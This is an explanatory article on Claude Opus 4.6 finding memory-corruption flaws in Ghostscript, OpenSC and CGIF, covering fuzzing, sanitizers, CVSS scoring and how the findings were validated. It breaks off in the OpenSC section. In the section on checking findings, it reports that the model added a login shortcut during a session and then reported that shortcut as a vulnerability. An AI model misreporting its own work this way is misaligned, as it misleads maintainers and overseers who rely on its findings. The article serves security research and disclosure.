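# The flaws Claude Opus 4.6 found in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF

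## What Anthropic reported, and the terms needed to follow it

On 5 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest large language model. The same day its Frontier Red Team, which tests what new models can do in areas where misuse would be dangerous, published a report on the model's ability to find security flaws in other people's software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse.

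A vulnerability is a bug that someone could use to make software do harm, rather than one that only makes it fail. Much of the press coverage called the 500 flaws "zero-days". In *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, Nolan (2026) explained zero-days as flaws unknown to the people who wrote the software or have to fix it. In an open-source project, the maintainers are responsible for fixing flaws. They look after the code and its releases, often as volunteers and often without security staff.

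Carlini and colleagues described three of the flaws, one each in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, and wrote that the maintainers had already patched all three. They named no other projects. They had begun reporting the remaining flaws privately and were working with maintainers on fixes. This practice, in which the finder withholds the details until maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, is called coordinated disclosure. Outsiders could therefore examine only three of the more than 500 findings, and people began arguing over the total almost at once.

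### The three programs

Ghostscript converts PostScript and PDF files into a form that a screen can display or a printer can print. PostScript is a programming language for describing pages, so a PostScript document is a program that Ghostscript has to run to find out what the page looks like. The project is more than 30 years old and written entirely in C. It runs on Windows, macOS, Unix-like systems and embedded devices, which are small computers inside other products. Its developers promote it as a compact print engine and file converter that other software can call from Python, C# or Java, so many people use it without knowing. For example, a website that makes a preview image of every PDF its visitors upload may well be running Ghostscript. The untrusted data is then the document, which anyone who can upload files to the site can supply.

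OpenSC is a set of libraries and command-line tools for smart cards, the plastic cards with a chip that people use to log in, encrypt mail or sign documents. Supported cards include the US government's CAC and PIV cards and cards that follow the OpenPGP standard. In OpenSC, the untrusted data is mostly the card's replies to the computer's queries. An attacker who builds or reprograms a card can make it send anything, but still has to get that card, or a device that imitates one, into a reader attached to the victim's machine.

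CGIF is much smaller, and its users are programmers, who build it into their own software. It is only an encoder, which takes pixels and writes a GIF image or animation. Carlini and colleagues called it a library for processing GIF files, but it does not read them. The danger therefore comes from the pixels it is given rather than from malicious GIF files. *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), Anthropic's later public record of the flaw, gives the example of an image-processing service that converts pictures to GIF, where an attacker can influence the pixel data by choosing the picture.

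On the social network Mastodon, dangoodin's *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim* listed the affected projects as "Ghostscript, OpenSC, lzw, and CGIF". This counts one project twice, because LZW is the compression method of the GIF format and the "lzw" code is part of CGIF. The extra entry probably comes from a slightly earlier reply in the same thread, in which another user tried to match the three examples to public code changes and linked the third to recent changes in "the lzw code". Trade press coverage, such as that of The Hacker News (2026), gave the same three names as the original report.

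### Memory corruption in C

All three flaws involve how programs written in C handle memory. Suppose a program sets aside a buffer of 10 bytes for a customer's name (a byte holds about one letter), and a 14-byte name arrives. A careful programmer adds a bounds check, which tests whether the data fits before the program copies it. Many newer languages do this automatically, but C leaves it to the programmer. Without the check, the first 10 bytes fill the buffer and the other 4 go into whatever memory comes next. This is a buffer overflow, the best-known form of memory corruption, in which a program writes to memory it should not touch.

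What happens then depends on what the next four bytes were for. Quite often nothing happens, because systems tend to hand out memory in rounded sizes. A request for 10 bytes may get 16, so the four extra letters fall into unused padding, and the bug can remain for years. If the next four bytes hold another value, such as the customer's credit limit, the program carries on with a wrong number.

An overflow becomes serious when the neighbouring memory holds an address, which is the location in memory where the program should go next or look for something. On a 32-bit machine an address is four bytes long. If the surplus letters are random, they form a nonsense address, and the program crashes because the operating system shuts it down when it tries to follow that address. If an attacker picked the letters, the program may go to a place the attacker chose and run instructions there with all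 the rights of the user who started it. Getting from a crash to control usually takes a lot more work, because modern systems shuffle the layout of memory at each start and block data from running as code, and some overflows never give an attacker control.

The effect of an overflow also depends on which region of memory holds the buffer. The stack holds each function's local data while the function runs. The program usually keeps the return address, where it resumes once the function finishes, next to that data, so an attacker can target it with a stack overflow. Compilers can place a check value in front of the return address and make the program stop if the value has changed, which turns a possible takeover into a crash. The heap holds blocks that a program requests while it runs and keeps for as long as it needs them. A heap block sits next to either another block or the memory system's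 own bookkeeping, depending on everything the program has requested and released so far. To exploit a heap overflow, such as the flaw in CGIF, an attacker therefore has to influence those requests and releases as well as the overflowing data.

### Finding such bugs, and proving them

Security teams have long searched for memory corruption by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. The simplest fuzzers generate random data. Coverage-guided fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches, save the inputs that reach new parts, and create variations of them.

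Fuzzing is cheap and has found many bugs, but it has two weaknesses that matter for the flaws in the later sections. First, it rarely reaches code that runs only when many conditions are met. If the program with the 10-byte buffer copies the name only for closed accounts, held in a foreign currency, in a file with a correct checksum, generated inputs will hardly ever reach the copy. Second, a fuzzer can reach a line without triggering its bug. It could run that same copy a million times with short names, report the line as covered, and never trigger the overflow. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of processor time.

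A harmless-looking overflow is hard to notice, as the padding case shows. An address sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program when it is built, can catch one. It surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and tests every read and write against it. With the sanitizer on, the 14-letter name stops the program at the first write past the tenth byte, even if an ordinary run would have finished without trouble, and the sanitizer reports the line responsible. Anthropic's team concentrated on memory corruption because a machine can confirm it in this way. A mistake in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user see a file, leaves the program running normally, so somebody has to argue that the behaviour is wrong.

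A proof of concept is an input that shows a bug is real. For Ghostscript, it was a file that makes the program crash. A proof of concept is usually much less than a working attack, though people outside the field often take the phrase to mean one. A crash proves that the bug exists and that outside data can reach it, but not whether anyone could do more with it. Carlini and colleagues noted of their own results that an input can crash a program without exposing a high-severity vulnerability. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that some of the flaws could crash a system and others could corrupt memory.

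### Fixes, releases and catalogue numbers

Maintainers repair a bug by making a commit, a recorded change to the project's source code. Most users install only releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes every few months or, in some cases, once a year. Until the next release, anyone can read the commit and learn about the flaw, but people who install the newest official version still get it.

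On 20 February, fifteen days after the announcement, Malcolm (2026) looked for the three fixes and posted the results to a security mailing list as *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*. The CGIF fix was in release 0.5.1. Malcolm found commits that appeared to be the fixes for Ghostscript and OpenSC, but neither was in a release yet. The maintainers had "patched" all three programs in their source code, but people who rely on official releases did not yet have the Ghostscript and OpenSC fixes.

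Malcolm also noticed that none of the three seemed to have a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Companies use an entry's number to scan their machines for the problem, and Linux distributions use it to decide which fixes to carry over into older versions. Malcolm wondered whether the missing numbers meant that the maintainers thought less of the findings than Anthropic did. That is possible, but a missing number is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic (2026) lets the maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory, and some of them ship the fix without one.

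### What "high severity" depends on

The usual way to put a number on severity is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and anything above that is critical. The base score is the sum of two parts, one for how easily an attacker can reach the bug and one for what the attacker gains. In the ordinary case, where the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own area of authority, the formulas are:

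- ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Each word or letter stands for a fixed value from the standard's tables. C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker changes data) and availability (the program stops working).

One example is a flaw in libpng, a library for PNG images, which the vulnerability database GCVE lists at 6.1. The code reads past the end of a heap block while it writes an image. The attack is local and simple and needs no special rights, but a user has to do something, such as open a file. That gives 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 1.83. A little data may leak, no data is altered, and the program can crash, so the impact is 6.42 × [1 − 0.78 × 1 × 0.44], or about 4.22. The total is 6.05, which the standard rounds up to 6.1.

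The score changes a lot when only the route or the gain is different. The first row below is the libpng flaw, and the others are hypothetical variations on it, scored with the same formulas.

| How the input arrives | What the attacker gains | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file that a user opens | A small leak and a crash | 6.1 | Medium |
| Over the network, with no action by a user | A small leak and a crash | 8.2 | High |
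| From a device that the attacker plugs in | Full control | 6.8 | Medium |
| A file that a user opens | Full control | 7.8 | High |
| Over the network, with no action by a user | Full control | 9.8 | Critical |

The third row is relevant to OpenSC. Even a bug that gives an attacker complete control can be rated medium if the attacker must be physically present with a device.

Claude models later found two similar flaws that Anthropic rated differently. Both are stack overflows in which the program copies data without limiting its length. Anthropic lists the one in Asterisk, a telephone-exchange program, as critical, and the one in OpenSC (a separate bug from the one in the February report) as low. The list doesn't include reasons, but the obvious difference is how the data reaches the program. Asterisk receives it in a message over the network. OpenSC reads it from a profile, a settings file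 that is normally already on the user's own computer, and a person who can rewrite that file usually already has most of what an attacker would want.

Severity is also a judgement. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as "the assessor's rating of impact" and allows for three assessors: Claude, an outside security firm, and the project's maintainer. They may disagree, and the maintainer usually knows best how people use the program. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the first announcement, reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, the maintainer, rated 14 of them high-severity. Carlini and colleagues gave neither CVSS scores nor maintainers' ratings for the three February examples. Anthropic's later record of the CGIF flaw gives a rating of "high",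 with Claude as the only assessor.

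## How the flaws were found and checked

### The set-up

Carlini and colleagues put Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, with the latest source code of an open-source project. The machine had ordinary programming tools: Python, standard command-line utilities, fuzzers, and debuggers, which pause a program and show what is in its memory. The team gave Claude no instructions for using these tools and did not write a custom harness, the code researchers often use to give a model the right files and guide it through a fixed series of steps.

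Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, told Nolan that the researchers asked the model to find security flaws in software they had selected, and that it worked out its own methods. The model therefore had a goal, even though Axios reported that it had "no specific instructions".

In March, the lead author, Nicholas Carlini, gave more detail in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, an episode of a security podcast hosted by Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian (2026). He said that most of the 500 flaws came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. Each project supplies the service with small programs that pass generated input to one part of its code, such as the function that reads a font. The team used these same entry points but had Claude, instead of the fuzzer, try to produce an input that would trigger the address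 sanitizer. The team repeated this about 20 times per entry point.

Repeated runs mattered because the model does something different each time. Carlini recalled entry points where only 2 of the 20 runs found a bug. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a given bug, 20 independent runs have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of finding it at least once. If the chance per run is only 2%, all 20 runs will miss the bug about two times out of three, so a project may still have bugs even if 20 runs find none.

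OSS-Fuzz therefore gave the model a ready-made entry point into each program, so the statement that there was no harness needs qualifying. But fuzzers had used the same entry points for years, and Carlini said the team chose them so that nobody could dismiss the code as untested. The model is also unlikely to have just run a fuzzer in the background, since OSS-Fuzz would probably have found those bugs already. According to Carlini, the model mostly read code, "to an annoying degree", and was clumsy with some of the tools. It had trouble typing commands into a running debugger, so it would restart the whole program each time to look one step further.

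### Why the team looked for memory corruption

Security researchers use the word "oracle" for an automatic test that gives a reliable verdict. Carlini told Connolly and colleagues that the oracle for memory corruption was a second copy of the program, built with the address sanitizer and running in a separate virtual machine. This copy ran each input the model supplied, and the verdict depended only on whether the sanitizer reported an invalid memory access, not on the model's opinion of its own work.

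Using a separate copy is important because the model can report a flaw that it introduced itself, which would not appear in a clean copy of the program. In later work, Carlini saw the model add a debugging shortcut to a program so that it could log in without permission, lose track of the change over a long session, and then report the shortcut as a vulnerability.

Logic errors can't be confirmed that way. Suppose an accounting program shows one customer another customer's invoice. This is a serious leak if the two are strangers, but the program is working correctly if one is the other's bookkeeper. Someone has to know who is supposed to see what to tell the difference, and the programmers may never have written that down. When Carlini later tried the model on content management systems, the software behind many websites, a second instance of the model checked each report by trying to reproduce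 the problem. Carlini then went through the serious ones by hand, "still very paranoid" that the model would lie.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave other reasons for the same focus in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, an April post about a later model. Programmers write operating systems, browsers and other critical software in C and C++. People have audited this code so often that the easy bugs are gone, which makes the remaining ones a good test of a model. The team also knew the field well enough to check the results efficiently. Because of this focus, the 500 findings reveal little about how well Opus 4.6 finds logic errors, which can be just as severe.

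### From a crash to a finding

To pass the first check, which was mechanical, the input had to cause a crash or a sanitizer report. A sanitizer report shows that this build of the program accessed memory it should not have when given this input. That rules out the bugs that language models hallucinate, which had become a burden on maintainers. It does not show that an attacker could supply the input or would gain anything by doing so.

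In the earlier example of a 10-byte buffer for a customer's name, a fuzzing entry point might pass a 14-letter name straight to the function that copies it, and the sanitizer would report an overflow. If the order form in the finished program cuts every name to 10 letters before it reaches that function, the report is correct, but no customer can cause the overflow. Carlini said that with the OSS-Fuzz entry points, the model often found crashes that the real program could never produce. Sometimes the bug was in the small testing program itself, and the model reported it repeatedly.

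Other crashes are reachable but of little use to an attacker. A common kind is a read from address zero, which programs use to mean "no address". Operating systems normally leave that part of memory empty, so the program stops. Carlini found that results improved when the model was told to ignore such crashes.

Later work on Firefox suggests how few bugs may be vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of them real bugs according to the April post by Carlini and colleagues. Only 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated one report in eight high-severity. This ratio probably understates the quality of the February findings, because Mozilla had asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that might have no security implications, whereas the February crashes went through several more filters before the team counted them.

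Claude itself then reviewed the crashes critically, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. One bug can cause several different crashes. For example, names of 11, 12 and 13 letters all overflow the same buffer, but the program may fail in a different place each time. If the duplicates were left in, 50 bugs could be counted as 500.

The critique and the ranking are weaker evidence, since the model is judging its own findings. In the later work on websites, Carlini had a reviewing agent give each report a CVSS score, and called the scores "fake" but good enough to decide what to read first. Outside reviewers agreed exactly with the severity ratings from Mythos Preview, a later model, in 89% of 198 reports. But eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that in a larger batch the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real and only 62.4%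 kept that rating.

Anthropic's security researchers then validated each vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both. Carlini and colleagues did not describe how validators worked, but Ben Asher and colleagues did for their first Firefox bug. One researcher reproduced it in an independent virtual machine with the latest release, two more validated it, and the team filed a report with a description and a proposed patch. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more crashing inputs.

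A human validator, unlike a sanitizer, can consider whether the real program ever passes such data to the faulty code, but the answer depends on how well the validator knows the program. Ben Asher and colleagues admitted that they might miss something critical about a codebase and that there was "always room for error". *About this dashboard* and its companion pages, which Anthropic published later, define "true positive" to include real bugs in code that Anthropic describes as not typically reachable.

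Writing a patch also checks the diagnosis. If a researcher changes one line, runs the same input again and gets no sanitizer report, that line was probably the cause, provided the program still does everything else it should. A patch doesn't show how severe a flaw is, since maintainers fix harmless overflows too. Writing the patches was partly a courtesy to the maintainers, though Carlini said in March that reviewing a model's patches can take a developer almost as long as writing them.

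Carlini and colleagues tuned the process to reduce false positives, so it may well have discarded some real flaws. The process also meant that human time limited how much they could report. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini telling a security conference that he had not had time to check several hundred crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, so its maintainers had not seen them.

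### What Anthropic did not publish

Coordinated disclosure is a good reason not to name the other projects while their flaws remain unfixed, but it less clearly justifies leaving out totals, which would not have helped an attacker.

The most useful missing figure is the number of candidates that Claude and the human reviewers rejected. If they kept 500 of 600, a maintainer could almost trust the model's raw output, but if they kept 500 of 50,000, the results depended mostly on the filtering. At the Firefox rate of one high-severity flaw in eight reports, 500 would imply about 4,000 distinct crashes. This is a rough guess, because Firefox is unusually well defended and Mozilla applies its own standard. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the false-positive rate before and after Claude's self-checks and for the number of flaws already patched, but its article gave neither figure. Anthropic's later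 dashboard publishes counts for each stage, but only for all its models combined.

Carlini and colleagues did not give the cost either. In the April post, they described a benchmark with roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. If the February search was of similar size, 20 passes would have taken about 140,000 runs. Carlini told Connolly and colleagues only that he had spent "lots of money" on such work over the previous couple of months.

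The lack of a severity standard is a bigger problem, because the claim was about high-severity flaws. Carlini and colleagues did not define "high" or say whether the final rating came from Claude or from the people who validated its findings. The April benchmark suggests that the typical finding came with proof of a crash, not of a takeover. It graded the worst crash a model could produce on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. With one run per entry point, Opus 4.6 reached the first step between 150 and 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. The 500 flaws may still be serious, since a flaw may allow much more than the model managed to do with it.

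Anthropic repeated the figure on 20 February, when it launched Claude Code Security. This time it wrote of "over 500 vulnerabilities" but did not call them "high-severity", and said it was still working through triage and disclosure with maintainers.

### The first reactions

Many programmers already distrusted AI-written security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, had just ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after false reports overwhelmed him. Several commenters mentioned this in *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

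One participant in that discussion thought the three examples "could very well be cherrypicked" and wanted the full list of CVE numbers and CVSS scores. Another would have been more impressed by a reviewed paper on five to ten flaws that described the whole process and how each project's developers responded. On Mastodon, people replying to dangoodin asked for links to the fixes and for the false-positive rate, including whether Claude had flagged 500 candidates, 5,000 or five million. One person found the number 500 suspiciously round, although Anthropic had written "more than 500".

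Carlini and colleagues did, in one sense, cherry-pick the three flaws. They chose them to illustrate methods and introduced them as ones "which we believe demonstrate the unique advantages LLMs have over other tools". The three therefore don't show the average quality of the rest.

Some of the other objections have been answered. One participant in the Mastodon thread accused Anthropic of claiming credit for a Ghostscript flaw that the maintainers had already disclosed and fixed. Another pointed out that Claude had used the old fix as a clue to find the same mistake in a different place. Somebody else had heard that the model ran with reduced safeguards, but Carlini later said that the team used the same production model that customers get, with slightly earlier access. By 6 February, a reader had linked to public code changes fixing all three flaws in the thread started by lebovic (2026),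 *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*. These changes show that the maintainers acted on something, but not how severe it was.

Other critics accepted that the bugs were real but doubted that they were hard to find. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the results "amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026). A commenter on his post replied that Ghostscript is so old and messy that any tool would find something in it, even a text search for unsafe functions, and asked for a comparison with standard code scanners on curated tests. Anthropic's February post contains no such comparison, so this objection stands. The point about text search is weaker, because a search lists every use of a function, safe or not, and somebody still has to work out which ones can overflow. People are not very good at this.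 One programmer in the Mastodon thread described rereading part of a network library specifically to find integer overruns and still missing several.

David Chisnall, also replying to dangoodin, wrote that programmers who make a mistake in one place tend to repeat it elsewhere, so a known bug is a good guide to unknown ones. Coccinelle, a tool for finding and changing code that matches a pattern, can search for such variants, and the OpenBSD operating system project expects anyone who finds a security bug to look for similar ones and fix them all. But few projects use Coccinelle, and a thorough search by hand is so expensive that almost nobody does it. Chisnall thought a language model would be well suited to this kind of loose matching and probably cheaper than a person. On this account, Claude's work on Ghostscript applied an old practice that language models could make affordable.

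The most forceful defence came from Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher and one of the podcast hosts who interviewed Carlini in March. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 8 February, Ptacek argued that vulnerability research may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. He reasoned that bugs follow patterns, which a model can learn from a huge public record of earlier bugs, and that the work is largely a search in which tools give quick feedback on each attempt. He also asked why companies with so much money would fake results they could buy.

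The first argument fits the set-up closely, since the sanitizer supplied this kind of feedback, and it makes a large number of real findings plausible. It does not show how severe those findings were or how many candidates were rejected. The argument about money addresses suspicions of fraud, but many of the sceptics had only asked for figures.

*LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a practitioner's blog post, assumed that models can find vulnerabilities and raised concerns about the consequences. Maintainers of many open-source projects are already close to burnout, and security fixes take more effort and cause more stress than ordinary ones. A sudden flood of reports would therefore create an enormous amount of work for them, even if every report were correct.

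## Ghostscript: a missing bounds check

### From an old fix to a new flaw

Claude first tried a fuzzer on Ghostscript, then read the code directly, but neither turned up anything significant. It succeeded on the third attempt by reading the project's change history, which lists every commit with a short message from the developer and the lines added or removed. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude soon came across a commit that looked like a security fix.

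Cyber Security News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the commit added stack bounds checking to Ghostscript's font handling. Claude reasoned that the code must have been vulnerable without the check. The team had given Claude the latest version, which already had the check, so Claude looked for other places that called the same function. It found an unprotected call in gdevpsfx.c and then made a document that crashed Ghostscript.

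Claude had already located a suspected mistake in Ghostscript's code, and the crash confirmed it. With a fuzzer, the crash comes first, and a person works back from it to the mistake.

A commenter in the thread started by lebovic wrote that applying an old fix to a different location "does not look too difficult". That is fair of the last step, since comparing two calls to one function doesn't take long. Finding a useful commit in the history of such an old project is harder, because most changes have nothing to do with security. Whoever made the earlier fix also had good reason to check the other calls, yet this one stayed unprotected.

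### Why the earlier fix did not cover it

A fix often protects only the code path through which someone found the bug. Suppose a shop's software has a function that copies a customer's name into a 10-byte buffer, and both the order form and a tool for importing old records call it. A customer with a 14-letter name crashes the order form. A programmer adds a length check to the form, confirms that the name no longer causes a crash, and closes the report. The import tool still passes long names to the function without checking their length.

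Putting the check inside the shared function would protect both callers. But a C function typically receives only a buffer's address, not its size, so the programmer would have to pass the size as well and edit every caller. The caller may also be better placed to handle bad data, for example by asking the customer for a shorter name. Putting the check in the caller is therefore reasonable, as long as somebody reviews every caller.

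It is easy to miss a bounds check when handling fonts in Ghostscript. The security company Rescana said the flaw was in the handling of Type 1 charstrings. Type 1 is an old PostScript font format, and a charstring is the small program inside a font that draws one letter. The program puts numbers on a stack, then gives a command that uses them, such as "draw a line".

Ghostscript processes charstrings when it draws text on a page and when it converts a font to include in a new PDF. The file gdevpsfx.c is part of the conversion code. *Ghostscript Artifex Ghostscript*, stack.watch's running list of the program's known vulnerabilities, puts the file under Pdfwrite, the component that writes PDF files. The earlier fix was probably in the drawing code, although Cyber Security News did not say so.

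Ghostscript's developers have had to return to a fix before. In version 10.04.0 they corrected a function that mishandled unusually long encodings of characters, which could let a document reach files outside the permitted folder. The fix was incomplete, and they had to repair the same function again in 10.05.0. The stack.watch list includes another flaw, in a different part of the program, that also resulted from an incomplete fix. The fault left for 10.05.0 was in the function they had just edited, whereas a second caller in another directory is easier to miss.

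In September 2026, stack.watch listed another bug in gdevpsfx.c, the file that Claude singled out. The bug, CVE-2026-103226, is a stack overflow. The developer who fixed it put the check in the loop that reads the font instead of in the function that overflowed, to match the rest of the code more closely. The flaw was still present in a release that came out after Anthropic's announcement, so it is either a separate mistake or one that the fix for Claude's finding did not cover. No published account connects it to Claude's finding.

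### Which kind of bug it was

The Hacker News called the flaw a missing bounds check, which matches the fuller account in Cyber Security News. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) called it a "stack buffer underflow", in which a program accesses memory before the start of a buffer rather than past its end, as it would in an overflow.

The two descriptions can both be true, because a missing check can cause an underflow. If the pile has room for ten numbers and a charstring puts eleven on it, the last one lands past the end, which is an overflow. If a command needs four numbers and the pile holds only three, the program looks for the fourth in the memory before the first, which is an underflow. Programmers call such a pile a stack, and they often keep it in a region of memory that is also called the stack, so "stack bounds checking" could refer to either.

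The severity of the flaw depends on the direction and on whether the program reads or writes there. A stray read usually causes a crash or leaks a little data, but a stray write can overwrite the return address.

SC Media did not explain where its term came from. The same term appears in OSS-Fuzz's *osv-2025-63* (2025), a record of a bug that Google's fuzzing service found in Ghostscript's Type 1 interpreter in January 2025. The program read four bytes from the wrong side of a buffer, and the developers fixed the bug. No source links that record to Claude's finding, but it shows that fuzzers reach Ghostscript's font code and find similar bugs there. "Missing stack bounds check" is the best-supported name for the flaw Claude found, but it remains unclear whether the flaw led to an overflow or an underflow.

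### How severe it was

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated that the flaw could crash Ghostscript. They listed it among their high-severity findings but published no evidence that anyone could use it to read data or run code. The flaw has no CVSS score on record.

Under the formulas given earlier, the score would depend on how the file reaches Ghostscript and what it does there. If a user has to open the file and the only effect is that Ghostscript stops working, the ease of attack is 1.83 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The total rounds up to 5.5, which is medium. If a server accepts the file over the network without any user action and the effect is the same, the ease of attack rises to 3.89 and the score to 7.5, which is high.

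That second score assumes that the crash takes the whole service down. Many websites start a fresh copy of Ghostscript for each document, so a crash affects little beyond the attacker's own upload. If the loss of availability is rated low instead of high, the network score drops to 5.3. A high rating is therefore easiest to defend if the flaw could do more than crash the program. Nobody has publicly shown that it could, though the team may have had unpublished reasons for thinking so.

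The scores of similar Ghostscript bugs vary too much to settle the matter. On the stack.watch list, two stack overflows from September 2025 in the code that writes PDFs score 4.3 each. The later overflow in gdevpsfx.c scores 5.3, and an overflow from March 2025 in code that writes out font data scores 7.8. This spread must reflect both real differences between the bugs and the habits of the scorers.

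The location of the faulty call probably limits who was exposed. A website that turns uploaded PDFs into preview images doesn't need to write a new PDF, so it may never run the code in gdevpsfx.c. A service that converts PostScript to PDF, or shrinks PDFs for email, is more likely to run it. This is an inference from the file's purpose, and the developers haven't published a list of affected uses.

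CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists a 2017 Ghostscript flaw among those it knows attackers have used. The flaw let a malicious document run commands by bypassing SAFER, the mode meant to keep documents away from the rest of the computer.

A mistaken catalogue number could make Claude's finding look equally dangerous. Rescana's post linked the finding to CVE-2024-29510, with a note that the link was disputed. That number belongs to an older printer driver bug, unrelated to charstrings, that also allowed an attacker to escape SAFER. The developers fixed it in version 10.03.1, and stack.watch dates the entry to July 2024, about a year and a half before Anthropic's announcement.

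It is unclear whether the flaw ever got its own CVE number. Malcolm found none on 20 February. In the notes for their next release, Ghostscript's developers wrote "CVEs: TBC (Two applied for)" without naming the flaws, so one of the two may have been for the flaw Claude found. By November stack.watch had three Ghostscript entries for 2026, but all three concern flaws that the developers fixed after this one, in version 10.08.0. According to the site, some vulnerabilities may be listed under another product's name, so this flaw could have a number that doesn't appear among the Ghostscript entries.

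### The fix and the first release with it

Malcolm wrote that commit 4e392a82 "appears to be" the fix. The commit refers to bug 709080 in Ghostscript's bug tracker. Outsiders could read the changed code, but they could not open the bug report at the time. A reader in lebovic's thread had already linked to a Ghostscript change on 6 February, so the fix was public within a day of the announcement, if not earlier.

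The newest official version at that point was 10.06.0, which the Ghostscript website dates to 9 September 2025. The next was 10.07.0, dated 16 March 2026. *CVS commit* (wiz, 2026) updates the program directly from 10.06.0 to 10.07.0 in pkgsrc, a collection of ready-to-build software, and includes a copy of the 10.07.0 release notes.

Judging by the dates, version 10.07.0 is very probably the first release with the fix, though the release notes mention neither the commit nor the bug number. Developers sometimes split off the code for a release weeks in advance and then add only selected changes, but they would have had little reason to leave out a security fix they had already made.

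Anyone who relied on official releases therefore had to wait 39 days for the fix after Anthropic announced that the maintainers had patched the flaw. During that time, both the corrected code and Anthropic's account of how Claude had found the flaw were public.

People who get Ghostscript through an operating system usually wait a little longer, unless their supplier adds the fix to an older version. Osipov prepared FreeBSD's update on the day 10.07.0 came out, and FreeBSD added it on 23 March after review (Osipov, 2026, in *git*). The pkgsrc update followed on 26 March. Suppliers can also release an update without the fix they announced for it, as Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, once did with a different Ghostscript flaw. That omission later received its own CVE number.

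### Six later findings

Anthropic later disclosed other Ghostscript flaws that are easy to confuse with the February one. Its *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* covers six buffer overflows, four on the heap and two on the stack, and credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding them. They entered Anthropic's tracker on 29 March, well after the company announced its 500 findings, so they are not part of that total.

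Anthropic hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to check the findings and prepare patches. The firm sent all six to the maintainers on 5 April and rated each one high. The maintainers acknowledged the report the same day. Anthropic dates the patch to 21 May, 46 days after the report. It made the details public on 17 August.

The patch probably reached users in version 10.07.1. Ghostscript (2026) described that version as a maintenance release that dealt with "a number of potential security issues", but didn't list them. One copy of the release notes is dated 19 May, two days before Anthropic's patch date, and another copy from Ghostscript is dated 7 May. Version 10.08.0 was out by 8 September, when Arch Linux's packager built *ghostscript 10.08.0-1* (2026).

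| Ghostscript version | Date | Fixes relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| 10.06.0 | 9 September 2025 | None; it predates Claude's February finding |
| 10.07.0 | 16 March 2026 | Very probably the February finding |
| 10.07.1 | 7 or 19 May 2026 | Probably the six overflows from Trail of Bits |
| 10.08.0 | By 8 September 2026 | The later overflow in gdevpsfx.c, CVE-2026-103226 |

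## OpenSC: unchecked string joining, and whether it was a vulnerability

### Joining strings in C

The OpenSC finding concerns strcat, a standard C function that appends one string to another. C marks the end of a string with a byte whose value is zero. Strcat finds that byte in the first string, copies the second string starting there, and writes a new zero at the end. It doesn't receive the size of the buffer that holds the first string, so the programmer has to make sure beforehand that the result fits.

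Suppose a shop's software builds an address label in a 32-byte buffer. It copies in a name of 12 letters, then calls strcat to add a street of 11 letters and again to add a town of 8. The 31 letters and the closing zero exactly fill the buffer. If the street had 15 letters instead, the label would need 36 bytes, and the last call would write four bytes past the end. Each piece fits on its own, so a programmer who compares each one with the size of the buffer will miss the problem.

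A safer function, strlcat, also takes the size of the buffer. The buffer already holds 27 letters when the program adds the town, so strlcat copies only the town's first four letters, leaving one byte for the zero. It returns 35, the length of the full label, which the programmer can compare with the buffer's size, 32, to detect that the label was cut short. The function comes from the OpenBSD project, and other smart-card software also includes a copy. Pcsclite's *CVS libmusclecard/src* has OpenBSD's version from June 2003.

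Replacing strcat with strlcat prevents the memory corruption by cutting the text short, but this can cause other problems. A shortened label is only a nuisance, but a shortened file path may lead to the wrong file. The programmer still has to decide how to handle text that doesn't fit.

### How Claude found the call

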